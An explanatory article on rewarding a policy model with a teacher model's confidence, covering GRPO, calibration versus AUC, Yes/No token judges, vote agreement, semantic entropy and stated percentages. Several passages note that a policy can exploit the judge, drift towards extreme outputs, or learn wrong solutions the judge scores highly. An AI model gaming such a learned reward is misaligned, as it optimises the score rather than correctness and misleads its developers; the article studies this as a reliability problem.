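# A teacher model's confidence as a reinforcement-learning reward, and how reliable it is

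## What is a confidence reward, and where did the idea come from?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, by sampling responses from it, giving each a score called the reward, and making high-scoring responses more likely. A confidence reward measures how confident a second language model, the teacher, is in either the policy's response or the teacher's own answer to the same question. This doesn't require anyone to supply a correct answer. The policy is also called the student when the teacher is the stronger model. The teacher is usually frozen, meaning that its weights don't change during training.

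A confidence reward is attractive because it needs no answer key, and many questions don't have one. Where a key exists, a program can compare the policy's final number with the known solution, or run the policy's code against a set of tests. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, and much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning and coding relies on it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists areas that verifiable rewards don't cover, including creative writing, open-ended question answering and long agent tasks with several acceptable outcomes. Keys run short even in grade-school mathematics, where a reward that needs none can use both labelled and unlabelled problems. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) had 7,356 labelled training problems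 from GSM8K, a standard collection, and about 385,500 more from an augmented set that they treated as unlabelled.

A teacher can supply the missing reward in three ways. It can grade the policy's answer by estimating the probability that the answer is right. It can also answer the question several times itself, and the policy is then rewarded for matching the most common answer, called a pseudo-label because it stands in for a known solution. Finally, the policy can be rewarded for writing text that raises the teacher's confidence in its own answer or next word. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), for example, the policy scores well by picking words after which the teacher's top next-word probability stays high.

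### How a score becomes an update

A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training. Write $q$ for the question, $y$ for the rollout, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid q)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ produces that rollout. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the weights so that the expected reward $J$ goes up:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,A(q,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q)\,\right]$$

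The first factor, $A$, is the advantage, which is how much better the rollout's reward was than usual for this question. The second factor is the change in weights that would make this rollout more likely. The update therefore raises the rollout's probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The expectation is an average over sampled rollouts.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula from the expected reward alone. The difficulty is that changing the weights also changes which responses the policy produces. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ turns that effect into an average over responses the policy has already produced, which can be estimated by sampling. The derivation never differentiates the reward itself, so the reward can be any number, whether a checker's 0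 or 1, a person's rating or a teacher's probability. This makes a confidence reward easy to add to existing training code, but it also means the code won't detect when the teacher is wrong.

It remains to say what "usual" means. An older method, PPO, trains an extra network about as large as the policy to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which is now very common. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question, scores each one, and compares each with the rest of its group:

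$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every word of rollout $i$ then gets the same advantage $A_i$. The method also removes the incentive to change any word's probability by more than a small ratio in one update. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, but a group of four is enough for an example. If a teacher's confidence in four rollouts is 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.255, and the advantages are +1.18, +0.78, −0.78 and −1.18. If a second teacher's confidence in the same rollouts is 0.99, 0.98, 0.94 and 0.93, the advantages are identical, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the information that this teacher was nearly certain about all four.

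Most training methods subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities drift from those of a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy from an earlier point, usually the start of training. This is called the KL penalty because the drift is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it word by word as $\rho - \log \rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for the word divided by the policy's. If the two agree, $\rho$ is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the policy makes a word twice as likely as the reference model does, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.19, which *DeepSeekMath* multiplied by a coefficient of 0.04. PPO-style training includes the same penalty in the reward, while GRPO keeps it as a separate term so that it doesn't affect the advantages.

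Several recent recipes omit the KL penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools, dropped it to give the policy more room to explore, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it while scoring answers with a rule-based verifier. This seems reasonable with an answer checker, which is about as reliable on unusual text as on ordinary text, but a teacher's confidence may not be. *DeepSeekMath* says the penalty was originally meant to limit over-optimization of a learned reward model, and a teacher is much closer to a learned reward model than to a checker. *TACT* (2026), which trains an English tutor against a frozen judge, kept the penalty at a coefficient of 0.02 to limit drift, even though its judge could see reference responses.

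### Confidence and correctness

A model can be confident in a wrong answer, and *DE-Venus* (2026), a training framework that implements several confidence rewards, warns that an overconfident policy may reinforce its own errors. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an example in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was trained on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, with the majority answer among its own samples as the pseudo-label. Nearly all of those majority answers were wrong. Training pushed the share of samples giving the most common answer towards 100%, as the reward was designed to do, but accuracy on the validation problems fell to zero. This is close to a worst case, because the policy was its own teacher and the problems were far too hard for it.

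Developers who have an answer key sometimes use it to avoid rewarding wrong answers that the teacher is confident in. *OPOD* (2026) includes a reward for the probability that a teacher gives to the student's final answer, but applies it only when that answer matches the known solution. Without a key, developers can't make this check, so the reward's reliability depends on how well the teacher's confidence tracks correctness.

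"Tracks the truth" covers two properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so about 80% of the answers a calibrated teacher marks at 80% are correct. The usual summary number is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Discrimination means that right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines both properties. The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, called AUC or, in many papers, AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Random guessing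 gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a teacher answers ten questions and gets seven right. Its confidence is 99, 98, 97, 97, 96, 95 and 92 percent on the right answers, and 94, 91 and 91 percent on the wrong ones. Its average confidence is 95% but its accuracy is 70%, so it is badly calibrated, by 25 points. Yet of the 21 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher score in all but one, the pair with scores of 92 and 94. The AUC is therefore 20/21, or about 0.95. Subtracting 25 points from every score would make average confidence match accuracy but leave the AUC unchanged, since it depends only on the order of the scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can likewise inflate all its confidences equally and keep its AUC, which is a serious defect in the measure for a user who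 needs to know what "95%" means.

Miscalibration is less of a problem for GRPO. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, leaves the advantages unchanged, as the four-rollout example showed. An overconfident teacher that ranks answers well is therefore far more useful than a calibrated one that cannot rank them. For example, a teacher that gives 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5. All the scores in a group are equal, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing.

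This has limits, because the AUC stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores, while GRPO's advantages stay the same only if the scores are all shifted or stretched uniformly. A teacher that expresses its doubts within a narrow band of high scores and spreads out the rest will therefore distort the update, even though its AUC is unchanged. Absolute values also matter wherever a recipe uses a cutoff. For instance, Shen, Tu and Wang set a judge's score to zero when it falls below a threshold. A judge that scores 25 points too high would let a lot of bad reasoning pass a threshold chosen for a calibrated judge.

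*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that, across several model families, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but had high calibration error, much like the ten-question teacher's. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes the reverse problem, in which a model's confidence matches its average error rate but is a weak guide to which particular answers are wrong. It cites an average AUC of 0.79 for one well-known measure over 30 combinations of model and task. In its simulation of a system with an AUC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%, withholding the least confident answers until errors fall to 5% also discards 52% of the correct ones. This loss becomes negligible only at an AUC of 0.95 or above, which the paper puts far beyond any method reported for knowledge-heavy tasks, so the ten-question teacher is an optimistic example.

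A teacher's confidence can have a high AUC and still be a poor reward for GRPO. Researchers often compute AUC over a pool of different questions, where a teacher can score well by being confident on easy questions and unsure on hard ones. GRPO compares rollouts for a single question, and subtracting the group mean removes the effect of that question's difficulty. Confidence is therefore useful only if it separates good rollouts from bad ones within a question, which it may not do.

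Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LODESTAR*, show that a model can be confident in an answer based on bad evidence. They had a frozen model answer each question from ten retrieved passages, one at a time, and kept the answer with the lowest entropy, meaning the one where the model's probability was most concentrated. This raised the mean F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.477 for the retriever's top passage to 0.515. Yet the rule also selected misleading passages 30.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for picking at random. A passage that plainly states a false fact makes the model more confident, so the lowest-entropy answer sometimes comes from the worst evidence. To correct this, they added a short sentence to the prompt and trained it by reinforcement learning to raise the model's entropy on misleading passages. This increased F1 to 0.534, but the training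 relied on correct answers and two LLM judges to identify which passages were misleading.

### Where the idea came from

Reinforcement learning for language models first used confidence in preference comparisons, several years before anyone applied it to mathematics without answer keys. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains against the reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the comparisons instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this change in statistical terms, as replacing a human's probability of preferring one response with an AI's, which also introduces the AI's biases and overconfidence.

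Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to do this, in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful responses without using any human labels for harm. For each of about 183,000 prompts, they generated two responses and asked a "feedback model", in a multiple-choice question, which one better followed a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. They scaled the model's probabilities for options A and B to add up to one and used them as training targets for a preference model. These targets are called soft labels. A soft label of 0.7 for A keeps the feedback model's uncertainty, whereas a hard label would round it to 1. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, and Bai and colleagues suspected that this was because the probabilities were already fairly well calibrated.

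Bai and colleagues then let the feedback model reason in writing before choosing. This chain of thought made its judgements more accurate but its confidence less useful. The reasoning usually named the better response before the model chose a letter, so the probability was close to 0 or 1. They clamped the probabilities to between 20% and 80%, which helped slightly, and then to between 40% and 60%, which helped more and became the setting for their main results. Without the clamp, the trained assistants drifted towards more extreme responses.

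Such a tight clamp could help because it shrinks the score gaps that the policy can later exploit. In the usual preference model, the probability of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. A target probability of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of about 4.6, and a target of 0.6 to about 0.4, so clamping reduces the gap by a factor of more than ten. Clamping also loses information. If most of the raw probabilities were near 0 or 1, most of the clamped ones must have been exactly 0.4 or 0.6, which keeps the direction of each judgement but not its strength.

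Bai and colleagues mention an alternative to clamping, which is to sample several chains of thought for each comparison and see how the verdicts vary. In a separate test of the feedback model's accuracy, averaging the probabilities over five such samples gave a small further gain. They still clamped the probabilities for training. Much of the later work on confidence rewards uses repeated sampling, because it is often the most direct way to get a graded confidence from a teacher that reasons before it answers.

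A year later Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, at Google, tested the approach head to head against human feedback. They too used soft labels, and they asked for each comparison twice with the responses in swapped order, averaging the two results, because models tend to favour one position. Human raters preferred the AI-feedback summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time and the human-feedback ones 73% of the time, a difference too small to count, and split evenly when they compared the two directly. (Averaging over several sampled rationales, on the other hand, lowered the labels' agreement with people.)

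In the same paper, Lee and colleagues also describe direct RLAIF, which has no separate reward model. A frozen model rates each response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average rating, weighted by the probability of each number and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. This avoids relying on a reward model that becomes outdated as the policy's writing changes. Raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model built on a same-sized labeller's preferences. The reward comes directly from the teacher's probability distribution, but it doesn't quite measure confidence, because a teacher that is certain of a 5 gives the same score as one split evenly between 1 and 9.

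Shen, Tu and Wang avoid that ambiguity by asking the judge whether the student's reasoning is sound and allowing only two replies, "Yes" and "No", so the score and the confidence are the same number. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) had already dropped the separate teacher and replaced the checker's verdict in GRPO's advantage formula with the policy's own certainty about its words.

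## How is a teacher's confidence measured?

The cheapest measurement takes a single word. A developer shows the teacher a problem and a candidate solution, asks whether the solution is correct, and records the probability that the next word is "Yes". Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, write this score as

$$r(q,y) = p_T(\text{Yes} \mid q, y, I)$$

where $q$ is the question, $y$ the solution, $I$ the instruction to answer Yes or No, and $p_T$ the teacher's probability. Other papers ask for "True" or "False" instead and call the result P(True). Either way, the developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

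A model's vocabulary may contain separate tokens for "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a space in front. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of these variants. A developer who counts only one will get a low score whenever the teacher puts most of its probability on another, for reasons unrelated to the solution.

### The single-token reward, step by step

Shen and colleagues give the judge the question, the student's whole response and an instruction to reply only "Yes" or "No". When the response is a Python program, the judge reads the code but doesn't run it. One pass through the network gives a probability for each reply, and the reward is

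$$u = \frac{\log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})}{\tau}, \qquad r = \begin{cases} \sigma(u) & \text{if } \sigma(u) \ge a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The difference of logarithms is the log-odds of Yes over No. Suppose the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.30, with the other 0.10 spread over other words. The log-odds are log 2, or about 0.69. If the temperature $\tau$ is 1, the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns this into a probability of 0.67. This equals 0.60 divided by 0.90, so the probability given to other words does not affect the result. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds to 1.39, and the sigmoid then gives 0.80. Temperatures below 1 push scores away from one half, and temperatures above 1 pull them towards it.

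Any score below the threshold $a$ then becomes zero. Shen and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and a threshold of 0.35 for grade-school problems, and a temperature of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1 for competition problems. If the judge gives "No" twice the probability of "Yes", the score is 0.33 with the grade-school settings, so the reward is zero. With the competition settings, the score is 0.20, which is above the threshold and is kept. Before temperature scaling, the two thresholds correspond to "Yes" probabilities of 35% and 25%.

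Both settings change the gaps between scores, and therefore the advantages, but not the ranking of solutions that pass the threshold. The threshold also gives every rejected solution the same score, so a group that falls entirely below it provides no training signal.

The main weakness of a one-token verdict is that the judge can't write out any reasoning first, so it may miss an arithmetic error that it would have caught by redoing the calculation.

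### A test on pairs of solutions

Before training, Shen and colleagues checked how well the reward ranks solutions. They used 200 problems each from GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of grade-school word problems, and 78 from AIME, an American mathematics competition. For each problem, they sampled solutions from the untrained student and kept one right and one wrong. A judge ranked a pair correctly if it gave the right solution a strictly higher score, so guessing would succeed about half the time.

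They compared the single-token reward with several other scores. Token likelihood is the average log-probability that the judge gives to the words of the solution. For the rubric score, GPT-5.6 wrote a fixed list of criteria for each kind of problem, and the judge used it to rate each solution from 1 to 10. They also had the judge rate solutions from 1 to 10 after being shown a correct solution, which isn't possible on unlabelled problems but gives a useful comparison. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each judge ranked correctly.

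| Judge | Problems | Yes/No token | Token likelihood | Rubric score | Score with a reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 81.5 | 74.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | SVAMP | 93.0 | 79.0 | 82.0 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME | 91.0 | 93.6 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | GSM8K | 82.0 | 81.0 | 57.5 | 72.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | SVAMP | 87.5 | 79.5 | 62.0 | 80.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | GSM8K | 85.0 | 49.5 | 70.0 | 79.5 |
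| Gemma3-12B | SVAMP | 87.0 | 64.0 | 72.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | AIME | 84.6 | 37.2 | 61.5 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | AIME | 94.9 | 92.3 | 71.8 | 95.0 |

With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the single-token reward ranked 88.0% of GSM8K pairs and 93.0% of SVAMP pairs correctly. Token likelihood ranked 81.5% and 79.0% correctly, and the rubric score 74.5% and 82.0%. The single-token reward even beat the score with a reference solution on both sets. A separate classifier, which other researchers had trained to recognise correct GSM8K solutions, ranked 87.5% of GSM8K pairs correctly but only 80.5% of SVAMP pairs.

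A larger judge isn't always better, since Gemma3-12B did worse than the smaller Qwen3-8B on all three sets. The choice of judge affected the single-token reward much less than it affected token likelihood. The single-token reward's worst result was 82.0%, while token likelihood ranged from 93.6% with Qwen3-8B to 37.2% with Gemma3-12B, both on AIME.

On AIME, Qwen3-8B's single-token reward (91.0%) and its token likelihood (93.6%) are effectively tied, since the gap is only two of the 78 pairs. The tie is a little worrying because token likelihood doesn't measure whether a solution is correct. If it can still separate 93.6% of the pairs, the right and wrong solutions probably differed in ways that a judge could notice without checking the mathematics. The rubric score probably looks worse than it is, because whole-number scores from 1 to 10 often tie and the test counted a tie as a failure.

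Pair accuracy is more relevant to GRPO than an AUC pooled over many questions, because both solutions in a pair answer the same question. But all the wrong solutions came from the student before training, and a policy trained against the judge may learn to write quite different wrong solutions.

### Probabilities of the solution's own words

Token likelihood deserves a closer look, because it is easy to compute and often misleading. For a solution of $|y|$ tokens it is

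$$\ell(q,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_T(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$. The developer needs the teacher's probability for every token of a text that the teacher didn't write. The score is high when the policy writes what the teacher would have written, which includes its phrasing and layout as well as its mathematics. A correct solution in an unfamiliar style can therefore lose to a wrong one in a familiar style. Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them makes this worse in one respect, since every extra word lowers the total.

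*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compares average likelihood with the True/False probability on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, the expected calibration error was 0.38 for average likelihood and at most 0.34 for True/False. With Phi-2, it was 0.13 for average likelihood and at most 0.08 for True/False.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, keep only the tokens that make up the final answer, such as the number in the box at the end of a mathematics solution. If $A$ is the set of those token positions, the score is

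$$c(q,y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} p_T(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

One way to measure a teacher's confidence is to average the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of the final answer, using the rest of the solution only as context. The mean can hide doubt about a single token. If an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, the mean is 0.875, but the teacher's probability for the whole answer is only 0.5. The method also needs a final answer that a program can find, so it doesn't suit essays or open-ended advice. The reasoning often states the result just before the boxed answer, so the teacher may be confident mainly because it is copying a number, whether or not that number is right.

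Du and colleagues tested answer-token confidence on RewardMATH, where a model must pick the one correct solution out of ten, so random choice succeeds 10% of the time. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer-token confidence succeeded 27.1% of the time, against 16.6% for a Yes/No probability, 13.3% for a score out of five and 2.1% for perplexity, a measure of token likelihood. Perplexity's result was so far below chance that it suggests the measure was picking up something the wrong solutions had in common, such as their style. Larger models did better with answer-token confidence, succeeding 40.2% of the time at 32 billion parameters and 38.5% at 72 billion. Across eight models, the success of answer-token confidence on RewardMATH correlated at 0.83 with the model's own ability to solve mathematics problems.

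They also tested each score on problems from MATH500, a harder set than GSM8K, by using it to pick the best of 16 solutions that the model itself had written. Picking by answer-token confidence gave 72.2% accuracy, and picking by the Yes/No probability gave 67.4%. A plain majority vote over the 16 answers did better, at 78.2%, and weighting the votes by confidence added only one point.

The Yes/No probability did well for Shen and colleagues but poorly for Du and colleagues. Picking one solution from ten is harder than ranking a pair, but the prompts also differed. Du and colleagues told the model to verify the solution step by step before giving its verdict. This probably pushed the Yes/No probability close to 0 or 1, as step-by-step reasoning did with Bai and colleagues' feedback model.

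### Averaging over several lines of reasoning

Zhang and colleagues get the benefit of reasoning without relying on a single line of it. Their verifier writes $K$ separate checks of the same solution, each ending in a Yes/No probability, and the score is the average:

$$r_K(q,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_T(\text{Yes} \mid q, y, v_k, I)$$

Here $v_k$ is the $k$-th of 32 written checks. Even if each check ends near 0 or 1, the average can fall anywhere in between. In one example, a word problem gives the price of two streaming services as $10 each, with a 20% discount for taking both, but the solution takes the discount off a single $10 and charges $8 for the pair. A conventional verifier, trained to output a score directly, rated this solution 0.999. The averaged score was 0.0015, because the checks accounted for the word "each". On a harder problem with an algebra slip, the average was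 0.438, so the checks must have differed on whether there was an error.

Zhang and colleagues trained their verifier to write such checks, and an untrained judge may not gain as much from them. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares ways of getting a score from judges that are only prompted. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, beat taking the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. With this weighted average, judges that gave a verdict immediately beat judges that reasoned first in 30 of 40 cases. This favours the single-token reward when the judge can be called only once, but it doesn't settle whether averaging over many lines of reasoning would do better.

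A judge can also check the steps of a solution one at a time. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang et al., 2025) measures P(True) either once for the whole reasoning or separately for each statement, and averages the results in the second case. Averaging can hide a bad step. Nine statements at 0.95 and one at 0.05 average 0.86, even though one bad step is enough to invalidate a proof.

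### What the provider allows

All of these formulas need token probabilities. A developer who runs an open-weight teacher can read them directly, but a company that sells access to a model may not provide them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a documentation page about calling Claude through OpenAI's software kit, lists the log-probability field as always empty. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that a request for the 20 most likely tokens worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, even with reasoning switched off.

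When token probabilities are unavailable, the usual substitute is sampling. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a version of P(True) that asks the model the same question repeatedly and records how often it replies "True". This method needs only the model's text output, but it requires more calls and gives an estimate instead of an exact probability.

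### Agreement among the teacher's own answers

A teacher that answers the question itself, several times, doesn't have to judge anything. Its confidence in an answer $a$ is the share of its $N$ sampled answers that match:

$$C(a \mid q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise. Jang and colleagues give this formula for models that train on their own answers, but it works equally well with a separate teacher. The reward for a policy rollout could then be the share of teacher samples that reached the same answer.

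Agreement doesn't reflect how the policy reached its answer. Jang and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the temperature of water whose molecules form a rigid lattice. One response correctly picks 0°C, but its reason is that the other three options, including 32°C, are all boiling points. A vote would reward that response as much as one with sound reasoning. They found this problem was common when Llama3.1-8B-Instruct answered graduate-level science questions. They used a stronger model to check the reasoning, and even among responses with the highest agreement, the final answers were right noticeably more often than the reasoning was. Ranking responses by a confidence score that included the reasoning selected ones with fewer errors.

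Agreement can also be low because a question has many acceptable answers. If there are twenty and the teacher gives a different one each time, no answer gets many votes, even though every answer it gives is acceptable.

### Entropy over groups of answers

Entropy describes the whole spread of the teacher's answers, not just one answer as vote share does. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) starts from predictive entropy, which is the average surprise of the teacher's response, $-\sum_y p(y \mid q)\log p(y \mid q)$. The sum runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it exactly. Predictive entropy also treats "x = 3" and "the value of x is three" as different outcomes, so a teacher that only varies its wording looks unsure.

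Semantic entropy deals with the wording by grouping answers that mean the same thing. For free text, a second model decides whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so they go in the same group. For mathematics, comparing the final numbers is usually enough. If $S$ is the set of groups,

$$H = -\sum_{s \in S} p(s \mid q)\log p(s \mid q)$$

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) give two ways to estimate $p(s \mid q)$ in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. A developer with access to token probabilities adds up the probabilities of the sampled responses in each group and divides by the total for all sampled responses. Otherwise, the developer uses the fraction of samples in each group. The entropy is zero when every answer agrees. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SEED-GRPO* that its maximum is the logarithm of the number of samples.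 For eight samples, this is about 2.08 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.

Entropy gives one number per question, so it can't be used to rank the policy's rollouts and wouldn't work as a GRPO reward by itself. Chen and colleagues use it to adjust the size of the update instead.

### Eight answers, split six to two

Suppose a teacher answers a question eight times and gives 12 six times and 15 twice. The agreement on 12 is 6/8, or 0.75. The entropy is

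$$-0.75\log 0.75 - 0.25\log 0.25 \approx 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.56 \text{ nats}$$

(The estimate in *SEED-GRPO* weights each observed group equally instead of by its probability, and with these fractions it would give 0.84, so entropies from different papers aren't always comparable.)

The standard error describes how much the agreement would typically vary if the developer drew another eight answers. For a share $\hat p$ of $N$ independent samples it is

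$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{8}} \approx 0.15$$

That is large compared with the differences in confidence that the reward is meant to reflect. A teacher that answers 12 with 60% probability will give it exactly six times in eight about 21% of the time. For a teacher at 75% the figure is 31%, and for one at 90% it is 15%. Six out of eight is therefore an unsurprising result for all three teachers, though their confidence is very different. The estimate also moves in steps of 0.125, so one changed answer would take the agreement to 0.625 or 0.875 and the entropy to 0.66 or 0.38.

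The formula gives a standard error of zero when all eight answers agree, but a teacher that gives its most common answer only 80% of the time will still be unanimous in about one in six sets of eight. Choosing the most common answer after seeing the samples also biases the estimate upward. If a teacher is split evenly between two answers, the leading answer's share will average 0.64 instead of 0.5, because chance puts one answer ahead in about 73% of sets.

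Small samples also bias the entropy, and they again make the teacher look more certain than it is because they miss its rarer answers. If the teacher gives an answer 5% of the time, eight samples will miss it in about two cases out of three. *SENECA* (2026), which proposes a correction for small samples, notes that semantic entropy is typically estimated from only about ten. McCabe and colleagues measured the effect by comparing ten-sample estimates with estimates from 100 samples that also used token probabilities. The simple ten-sample estimate was too low on average. They corrected it by estimating how many groups the sample had missed, a problem ecologists also face when they count species. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, this cut the mean squared error for Gemma-3-12B from 1.79 to 0.69.

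That correction depends partly on how many answers appear exactly once, since many such answers suggest that sampling has missed others. The six-to-two split has none, so this part of the correction adds nothing for missing answers, but with eight samples it is a guess that none are missing. Taking more samples is the dependable remedy, but the standard error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Thirty-two answers would reduce it from 0.15 to about 0.08, and 75 would reduce it to 0.05 but require over nine times as many calls as the original eight.

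### A percentage in words

The developer can also ask the model to state its confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a prompt that shows the model a question and a proposed answer and asks for a confidence from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). The score is that number divided by 100. This method takes one call and works with any model that returns text.

When asked to state their confidence, most models give nearly the same number every time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from each of three models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the numbers clustered at a few high values even when the answer was wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026)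 reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. If these numbers were used as a reward, responses in the same group would often receive equal rewards.

A model may hold more information about its answer than its stated percentage conveys. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced how several models produce that percentage and found that they form an assessment while answering, store it just after the answer and retrieve it when asked for their confidence. That assessment explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities didn't, so the percentage reflects more than the answer's fluency.

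Training can widen the range of stated confidence, but reinforcement learning alone has trouble doing it. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalised the squared gap between stated confidence and correctness. Calibration error fell, but the AUC didn't improve. They explain this by showing that the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already outputs it. A model that almost never outputs "40%" therefore gets almost no training to output it, even when it would be appropriate.

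To fix this, they first use ordinary fine-tuning on examples spread evenly over the range. The target for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, it learns to state 70% confidence after a right solution and 20% after a wrong one. A developer could prepare a teacher in the same way, but would need some problems with known answers.

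## How does the teacher's confidence train the policy?

The teacher can grade the policy's rollouts, answer the question itself, or continue the policy's text. This choice determines how many teacher calls the training loop needs and whether any of them can be made before training starts.

### A teacher that grades each rollout

With a judge, one training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of questions and sample several rollouts for each from the current policy.
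2. Show the judge each rollout with its question, and ask whether the answer is correct.
3. Use the judge's probability of "correct" as the rollout's reward.
4. Subtract the group's mean reward and, in standard GRPO, divide by the standard deviation.
5. Update the policy's weights, discard the rollouts and start again.

The teacher is used only in step 2, where it scores each rollout once. The scoring can't be done in advance because the policy writes new rollouts at every training step. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on 32 questions per step, with eight rollouts for each. They ask the teacher about every rollout twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in opposite orders, and average the two probabilities. This takes 512 teacher passes per step, or 51,200 over a run of 100 steps, although each pass produces only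 a probability, not text. Before training, they calibrate the teacher by fitting a slope and an offset to its log-odds on 1,024 labelled solutions from other models.

The judge's question can also be about something other than the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) uses the same loop with questions such as whether the reasoning is logically consistent. A developer can therefore reward properties that an answer key doesn't cover.

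Training can also combine a judge with an answer key. On labelled problems, Shen and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer that the program can extract, and 0 if there is no answer to extract. On unlabelled problems, they use the judge's score. They compute a separate loss for each kind of reward and train the policy on a weighted average of the two.

Agnihotri and Kapoor use the judge for partial credit too. They split a solution into $n$ steps and ask which step contains the first error. If the judge gives step $k$ the probability $e_k$, and gives "no error" the probability $e_0$, the solution's progress is the expected share of steps before the first error:

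$$g = e_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n} e_k\,\frac{k-1}{n}, \qquad r = p + (1-p)\cdot 0.5\,g$$

Here $p$ is the judge's probability that the final answer is correct. Suppose two ten-step solutions both have a $p$ of 0.1, and the judge is certain that the first goes wrong at step 8 and the second at step 2. The first gets a reward of about 0.42 and the second about 0.15. An answer checker would give both zero. The difference matters on hard problems because the untrained policy failed all eight attempts on 823 of the 5,584 training problems, and a group of eight zeros provides no training signal.

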